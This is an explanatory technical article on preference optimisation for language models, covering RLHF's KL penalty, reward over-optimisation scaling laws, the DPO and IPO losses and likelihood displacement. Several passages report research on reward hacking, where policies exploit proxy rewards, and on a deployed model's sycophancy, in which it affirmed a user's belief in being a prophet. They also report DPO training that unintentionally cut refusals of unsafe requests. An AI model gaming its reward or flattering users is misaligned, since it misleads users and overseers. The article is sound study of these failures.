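# Preference optimisation objectives for language models and regularisation against distribution shift

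## Preference data, the KL penalty and the kinds of distribution shift

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. An annotator, either a person or a model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods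 include a restraint meant to keep the model near its starting point. Most of the technical debate in this field is about what that restraint does and when it fails.

### Responses, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For a prompt x it assigns a probability to every possible first token, then to every possible second token given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

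π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 200 tokens at 0.8 each give a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Such small numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so the methods work with logarithms and compare the model being trained, called the policy, π, with a fixed reference model, π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts. For a response y to a prompt x, their log-ratio, u = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), is positive if training has made the response more likely.

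A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. To turn such pairs into something a model can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and the chance that an annotator prefers y to y' depends only on the gap:

P(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 per cent chance. Adding the same constant to all rewards for a prompt does not change these probabilities. To fit a reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over pairs of preferred and rejected responses (y_w, y_l). A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 2 has a loss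 of 0.13, and one that it ranks wrongly by the same gap has a loss of 2.13.

The assumption is convenient but untrue. A single scale of rewards cannot represent cycles, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human judgements show such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also disagree. If half of them always choose y and half always choose y', the fitted reward gap between the two is zero, as it would be if every annotator were indifferent.

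### The KL-regularised objective

Given a reward, the standard objective is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses that the policy itself produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of the log-ratio u over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The regularisation strength β sets the price of moving away. This penalty was still the most common regulariser in RLHF in 2026, according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook now in its November 2026 edition.

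The best policy has a closed form, on which much of the later theory rests:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy does not affect Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective reaches its maximum only when π equals π_opt.

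Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | about 0.000000005 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.00007 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.9999 |

At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.35, with a KL divergence of 0.32. At β = 0.1, nearly all the probability is on C and the divergence is 1.61.

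The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's samples and becomes large when the policy often produces responses that are improbable under the reference model. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's samples instead, so it becomes large when the policy rarely produces responses that are common under the reference model. In the example, the two are nearly equal at β = 1 (0.32 and 0.33). At β = 0.1 the reverse KL is still only 1.61, but the forward KL is 11.4 because the policy almost never produces response A, which makes up half of the reference model's output. The standard penalty is the reverse KL, so it penalises lost variety fairly weakly. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL to the data.

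The closed form also shows that if the reward model overrates a response by 1, the optimal policy's odds of producing it rather than any correctly scored alternative rise by a factor of e¹ᐟᵝ. This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Why drift is dangerous

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses. Accuracy is a concern because developers fit the reward model to responses from the starting model, but the policy produces different ones as it trains. The further it moves from the starting model, the less relevant the labels are to its responses. For example, if longer answers are always better in the labelled data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any annotator saw.

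In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama prove that more data of the same kind may not fix this if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. With unlimited labels, the reward model converges to the best approximation of those preferences on the starting model's responses. This generally differs from the best approximation on the current policy's responses, and the gap between the two does not shrink as the dataset grows.

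The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for tracking true quality along whole training runs, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs, of which they kept a tenth for validation. On the rest they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they then optimised GPT-3 policies against those proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score; reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This is over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

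- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a sets the early gain and b the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, at about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

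One of their results weakens the case for the KL penalty in the standard objective. Adding the penalty did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence. It only made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the training early would. They warned that this might depend on their settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement-learning experiments without a penalty. On this evidence, KL divergence is a good measure of how far a single method has optimised, and penalising it limits that optimisation. It is a poor measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning reached a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect.

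### What later experiments changed

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as KL grew, and the reinforcement-learning formula above fitted them well. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (April 2026) also describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

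*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately a proxy reward model ranked the policy's own responses during training on the same summarisation task. Its accuracy fell towards chance level, 50 per cent, as KL rose, and the gold reward peaked near 100 nats before declining. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 37.8 to 26.9 per cent. The paper's remedy gives less weight to responses whose score, relative to others for the same prompt, would change sign under a small change to the reward model. It helped at β = 0.005 and 0.01, but at β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the KL penalty acts only as a brake, because stopping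 the policy in time is still useful if the gold reward would otherwise collapse.

How far the policy may safely go depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a policy with a KL budget of K nats can gain at most s√(2K) in average reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M random draws lies only about s√(2 log 2M) above the mean. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, so the KL budget should rise only with the logarithm of the data. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold reward closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy with noiseless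 labels), but plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990). The results are strong evidence that extra comparisons bring slowly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the square root. The experiment also did not train a policy; it selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model.

Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. One deployed example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model affirmed a user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. But the reward need not become less accurate in every run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model scored a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's answers as they changed over 25,600 samples per run. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Those questions had an answer key, which makes the setting easier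 than open-ended conversation, the source of most preference data. Reward error tends strongly to grow as the policy drifts, but the amount depends on the judge and the task.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

"Distribution shift" means a difference between the data that annotators labelled with their preferences and the data that the policy later produces or receives. The term covers three problems, and a method that fixes one may not help with the others.

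In the experiments above, the policy's responses move away from the labelled data within a single training run. Staying close to the reference model helps, as does good coverage, meaning labelled responses that resemble those a good policy would give. Another option is to refit the reward model for the responses the policy now gives. Ackermann and colleagues did this without new labels by giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent. Part of that gain came from also moving the KL reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, while the full method reached 71.7 per cent.

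Drift can also accumulate over rounds of training. Many developers train a policy, collect fresh labels on its responses, and train again. If each round penalises only the distance from its own starting point, the policy can move far from the original model through a series of small steps. Gao and colleagues assumed that the square root of KL adds up across rounds; on that assumption, four rounds of 10 nats each end 160 nats from the original model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold model as annotator. Fresh labels reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. Pooling all the labels and restarting from the fine-tuned model each round worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round began later rounds at a high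 KL, and those that had over-optimised badly did not recover. The runs used a β of only 0.0001, so these results describe training with very little KL regularisation.

The last problem arises even if the policy does not change. Users may send prompts unlike those in the training set, or the people whose preferences matter may differ from the original annotators or change their minds. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work that treats the reward as changing over time. In that work, gradually discounting old comparisons kept the resulting loss within a proven bound, while standard DPO degraded. Differences between people are harder to handle because pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of annotator produced them; Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more responses. A KL penalty addresses none of these problems, because it measures distance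 from the reference model, and a policy identical to that model can still be wrong for a new population.

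## The DPO loss and what it does to each response

RLHF starts from a reward and searches for the best policy under it. Any policy is the best one for some reward, and DPO uses the closed-form optimum to derive that reward from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore train the policy directly, until its corresponding reward predicts the annotators' choices.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the rearranged closed form of the previous section:

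r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is β times the log-ratio u. Nobody can compute the second for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = βu_w − βu_l = βh

Here h is the margin, the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The probability that an annotator prefers y_w is then σ(βh). DPO puts the policy in training in the place of π_opt and maximises the probability of the recorded choices. This means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

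L = −log σ(βh)

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by βu, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Training requires no sampling from the policy. It uses the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair under the policy and the reference model, and those under the reference model never change.

The three-response example from the previous section shows that cancelling the term loses no information about how the responses compare. At β = 1, the optimal policy has log-ratios of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 for responses A, B and C. These are the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z = 1.03. Rafailov and colleagues prove in general that, among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form βu, namely the one for which Z equals 1.

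A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward also splits into a reward for each token. *From r to Q* (2024) illustrates this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts. The paper inserts a wrong salary and job level into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The implicit reward changed mainly at the wrong tokens, although the training labels had only compared whole summaries. This single hand-picked example shows that such credit assignment can happen but doesn't establish how often.

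### The gradient and its weight

With respect to the model's parameters, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L = −β · σ(−βh) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

Gradient descent pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same coefficient on each. The weight σ(−βh) is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of −10 has a weight of 0.73, a pair with a margin of 10 has 0.27, and a pair with a margin of 50 has 0.007. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model's output degenerated.

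The weight shrinks but never reaches zero. If nothing in the data contradicts a pair's label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, which is why DPO has trouble with preferences that never vary.

### When DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derived the equivalence for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in Proposition 4 of *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when preferences do not follow this model, provided that some finite reward minimises the Bradley-Terry loss.

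The proof is by contradiction. The closed form turns each reward r into a policy whose DPO loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss of r, and every policy comes from some reward in this way. Suppose that r minimises the Bradley-Terry loss but its policy does not minimise the DPO loss. Then another policy has a lower DPO loss, so its implicit reward has a lower Bradley-Terry loss than r, which contradicts the assumption that r is a minimiser. Requiring a finite minimiser excludes data in which one response always beats another, because the loss on such data keeps falling as the reward gap goes to infinity.

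DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but it can be a poor one. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, and the data contain the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are then equal for all three responses, so both methods return the reference model unchanged.

The equivalence also depends on which responses the preference pairs cover. If the pairs include only some of the responses, many policies fit them equally well, and the loss does not determine which one training will find. The equivalence assumes, too, that training can reach any policy. Real training stops early, shrinks the parameters towards zero (weight decay) and uses a network of limited capacity. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the optima of DPO and RLHF can differ under such constraints. In a test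 with three responses, they added the same penalty on the policy to both objectives. The two learned policies were almost identical without the penalty and moved further apart as it grew. The researchers conclude that DPO's link with RLHF cannot by itself explain its practical success, and that the loss should be judged by its own properties.

### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They mainly compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

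In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. This made it possible to plot reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the true reward.

The summarisation experiment used GPT-J trained on Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61 per cent of comparisons and PPO 57 per cent. Each method used its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. When people compared the two directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

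The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. DPO did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for everyday use. DPO was also the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses in the dataset.

These results established DPO as a simple and competitive method, but its lead over PPO did not last. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned PPO more carefully, with larger batches among other changes, and trained models of up to 34 billion parameters. PPO beat DPO in every test, from dialogue to competitive programming, so at least part of DPO's 2023 lead probably came from a weak PPO baseline.

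### What the loss leaves undetermined

The loss contains the two responses' probabilities only through the margin. It does not constrain how much probability the pair has in total. In the following case, two very different policies have the same loss at β = 1:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.69 |
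| Policy P | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 2.94 | 0.05 |
| Policy Q | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 2.94 | 0.05 |

Policy P moves probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. Policy Q cuts the chosen response's probability to a third and moves the probability to unlabelled responses. The reverse KL from the reference model is 0.30 for P if the other responses keep their relative shares, and at least 0.60 for Q. An explicit KL penalty would reflect this difference, but the DPO loss does not.

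Preference accuracy, the usual training metric, has the same limitation. It is the share of pairs with a positive margin, and it is perfect for both P and Q. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states formally that high preference accuracy does not establish that the generated responses have improved.

Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and gives none to a third. The only preference pair in the data favours the first response over the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, although it mostly produces the response that the reference model never gives. RLHF with a KL penalty cannot return this policy, because its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy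 RLHF can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that other policies minimise it too.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes every policy that minimises the DPO loss when no response appears in more than one pair. A policy is optimal if it gives the rejected responses zero probability in the limit and each chosen response any probability above zero, however small. The regularisation strength β affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not which policies are optimal.

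The DPO loss can even be derived from an objective that encourages the probabilities of labelled responses to fall. With t = π/π_ref, each response contributes π_ref · t log t to the KL divergence. This contribution is lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, rather than at t = 1. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) considers a penalty that sums these contributions over the labelled responses only. Under this penalty, the optimal policies cut every labelled response to at most 37 per cent of its reference probability, as long as some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward. Substituting these policies into the Bradley-Terry model still produces exactly the DPO loss.

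These results concern which policies the loss allows, but training that starts from the reference model may not reach the bad ones. If every response had its own adjustable score, a gradient step on a single pair would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, so the chosen response would always gain probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that a response absent from the data receives no preference signal of its own. In a real language model, all responses share parameters, so a step that updates one response's score also changes the scores of many others. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts, eight possible responses and a shared network, DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23.

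### Why chosen responses lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The effect is common and persists as training continues. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data, 99.63 per cent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large falls in probability for both chosen and rejected responses on held-out test data, so the effect extends beyond the training pairs.

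Some fall is mathematically unavoidable. *From r to Q* points out that the average log-ratio over the reference model's own samples equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative as soon as the policy changes at all. In the three-response example at β = 1, it is −0.33. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue. The chosen responses then resemble the reference model's samples, so their average log-ratio should fall too. Consistent with this, in an experiment with Pythia 2.8B, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell during DPO when the model had first been fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Without that fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

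This cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped the fine-tuning. Pal and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2024. When the two responses in a pair are nearly identical, a step that makes the rejected one less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. According to *MaPPO* (2025), two groups, Pal and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues, showed by analysis and experiment that DPO's gradient often lowers the probability of the chosen response.

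Razin and colleagues tested the idea in a very simple setting, where a model was given a statement and replied with a single token to indicate whether it agreed. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on one prompt at a time, so neither long responses nor conflicting examples could explain the results. The chosen token's probability still fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs for each pair of tokens. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

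Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents its current context as a vector and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the direction is (−0.5, −1). A step of that size changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. The two negative words have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share.

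For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. It adds up the context vectors along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, by this score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring group and did worse with each step up in score, losing the most in the highest-scoring group. Pal and colleagues' measure, the number of edits between the two texts, did not predict the losses. The similarity that matters therefore seems to be in the model's internal representation rather than in wording.

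*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" that occurs when the policy did not generate the preference pairs. Lowering the probability of a response that is already improbable under the policy moves probability towards the policy's most probable response. All the other responses that the study tracked lost probability, including the chosen ones. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that much of the fall in a response's likelihood comes from large drops in a few tokens. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so one token that drops by 10 nats lowers the total more than 200 tokens that drop by 0.02 nats each. The total for a chosen response can therefore fall sharply while most of its tokens stay about as likely as before.

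### When the fall is harmless

Even at the exact optimum, a chosen response can be less probable than it was under the reference model. In the three-response example, annotators usually prefer B to A, so B is the chosen response in most comparisons of the two. B's reference probability is 0.30, but its optimal probability is 0.29 at β = 1 and 0.00007 at β = 0.1, because probability moves to C, which is better. A fall like this is harmless whenever the lost probability goes to responses at least as good as the chosen one.

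Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when probability shifts from the preferred response to similarly good ones, and "catastrophic" when it shifts to much worse ones. When they trained Llama-3-8B to answer "Yes" rather than "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the responses that gained most were the same word in lower case or with a space in front. They note that DPO has often improved models' general ability to follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting, since an open-ended request usually has many good answers.

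DPO can make a model refuse unsafe requests less often even when it is trained to refuse them. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70 per cent of prompts both responses were refusals, so the model was trained to prefer one refusal to another. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on unseen prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result. When they trained instead on responses from a varied set of models, labelled by people, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not drop. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses also prevented the drop. Adding a supervised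 term to the loss worked too, but less well.

Mathematics carries a similar risk because only a few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. The risk is greater when the labelled pairs cover the possible answers poorly, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against using DPO at all in that case.

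The evidence on ordinary text is less direct. In Pipano and colleagues' summarisation runs, the DPO policy's win rate against the model it started from fell from 51.8 per cent after one pass through the data to 45.0 after two and 34.7 after four, while the chosen responses kept losing probability. With a modified loss that reduced this drop in probability, the win rate stayed near 51 per cent throughout. This suggests that displacement contributed to the falling win rate, but the modified loss also changed how strongly training held the policy near its reference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of displacement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that a supervised term on the chosen responses largely prevents their probability from falling.

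## The IPO loss and preferences that never vary

DPO's margins can grow without limit when preferences never vary. Azar and colleagues traced this to the way DPO and RLHF convert preference probabilities into rewards. They proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), a loss that gives every pair a finite target margin.

### An objective without a reward

Azar and colleagues begin with the preferences themselves. Write µ for the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and P(y beats y') for the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y'. For each prompt, their general objective is to find the policy that maximises

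E[Ψ(P(y beats y'))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is sampled from the policy, y' is sampled from µ and compared with y, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. τ sets the regularisation strength, as β does in the RLHF objective.

This is the RLHF objective with the reward g(y), the average of Ψ(P(y beats y')) over responses y' drawn from µ. The optimum therefore has the same closed form, with g in place of r and τ in place of β.

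DPO and RLHF correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of q. Under the Bradley-Terry model, y beats y' with probability σ(r(y) − r(y')), whose log-odds are r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over opponents y' gives r(y) minus a constant that does not depend on y. Subtracting this constant does not change the optimal policy, so the objective has the same optimum as RLHF with reward r, and hence as DPO.

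Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale. Raising a response's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.73 adds one unit of log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.990 to 0.996. The first improvement changes the outcome of 23 comparisons in 100 and the second changes fewer than one, but both count equally in the objective.

### Why unanimous labels defeat the penalty

Suppose every annotator prefers y to y'. The log-odds of a probability of 1 are infinite, so the Bradley-Terry model can fit this preference only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives y' a probability of zero, whatever the value of τ, because the KL penalty for dropping y' is finite and cannot offset an infinite reward gap. For example, if the reference model splits its probability evenly between the two responses, the penalty is 0.69τ.

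Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples of labels are often unanimous. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 0.8 for the better response. Three independent labels all favour that response about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and ten labels do so 11 per cent of the time. A single label is always unanimous, and one time in five it favours the worse response. Fisch and colleagues note that many datasets have only one or a few labels for each pair of responses, while the policy may have billions of parameters to fit them. For such data, the optimum normally does not depend on τ.

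RLHF has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice its reward model provides some protection because it underfits. The ideal reward gap for a unanimous pair is infinite, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. If the learned gap is 3, for example, the optimal policy at τ = 1 multiplies the odds of y over y' by e³, or about 20. At τ = 10 it multiplies them by only 1.35, so increasing the penalty again keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this protection, although early stopping can still limit the margin.

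Azar and colleagues offer this account as an observation about practice and did not test it experimentally. Fisch and colleagues provide some indirect support. They trained an explicit reward model and then fitted the policy's margins to its reward gaps, which are always finite. On summarisation data in which they had artificially linked length to preference, this approach beat both DPO and IPO. On data without that bias, the methods performed about equally, so the reward model helped mainly when the labels were misleading.

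### Deriving the IPO loss

The infinite gap comes from the log-odds, so Azar and colleagues replace them with a bounded function. The simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. The objective is now the policy's average win rate against µ, minus the KL penalty. Write p(y) for the win rate of a single response, meaning its average probability of beating an opponent from µ. The optimum is

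π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y)/τ) / Z

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the margin between any two responses is at most 1/τ.

One could train this policy by reinforcement learning with p(y) as the reward, but estimating p(y) and running reinforcement learning are both costly. Azar and colleagues instead follow DPO's route and turn the optimum into a loss. Dividing the formula for y by the formula for y' cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives one equation for every pair of responses:

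h(y, y') = (p(y) − p(y'))/τ

Here h(y, y') = u(y) − u(y') is the margin of y over y'. The optimal policy satisfies all these equations at once. To find it, one can square the error in each equation and minimise the average over pairs drawn from µ:

E[(h(y, y') − (p(y) − p(y'))/τ)²]

Nobody knows the win rates, but the dataset contains labels. Let I be 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 if the annotator preferred y'. The next step is to replace the difference in win rates by this single label:

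E[(h(y, y') − I/τ)²]

The two losses differ only by a constant that does not depend on the policy (Proposition 3 of the paper), even though the substitution does not hold for each individual pair. If two responses are equally good, for example, their win rates differ by 0, but the average label is 0.5. Each square expands into h², a cross-term and a term that does not involve the policy. Only the cross-terms, which are proportional to E[h · I] and E[h · (p(y) − p(y'))], could therefore make the difference between the losses depend on the policy.

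Both turn out to be the same because h splits into a part for y and a part for y'. Averaged over opponents, the label I becomes p(y) from the point of view of y and 1 − p(y') from that of y'. This gives

E[h · I] = E[u(y) · p(y)] − E[u(y') · (1 − p(y'))] = E[(2p(y) − 1) · u(y)]

The last step holds because y and y' come from the same distribution. The other cross-term equals the same expression because the average win rate of µ against itself is one half. The labels are therefore correct on average, even though they are wrong for individual pairs. The proof requires that µ produced both responses independently, so it does not apply, for example, to a dataset that always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's.

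Each recorded comparison can be read in two directions: y_w against y_l with a label of 1, and y_l against y_w with a label of 0. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of h, so the average of the two squared errors is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

where h is again the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss for one pair:

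L = (h − 1/(2τ))²

### What the finite target changes

The gradient of this loss is

∇L = 2(h − 1/(2τ)) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

At τ = 0.1 the target margin is 5. Below 5, gradient descent widens the margin, as in DPO. At 5 the gradient is zero, and above 5 gradient descent narrows the margin. DPO's gradient weakens as the margin grows but never changes direction.

The difference is clearest for a single pair with many labels. If a share q of annotators prefer y, and no other pairs involve these responses, DPO's best margin is log(q/(1 − q))/β and IPO's is (2q − 1)/(2τ):

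| Share preferring y | DPO margin, β = 1 | IPO margin, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.50 |

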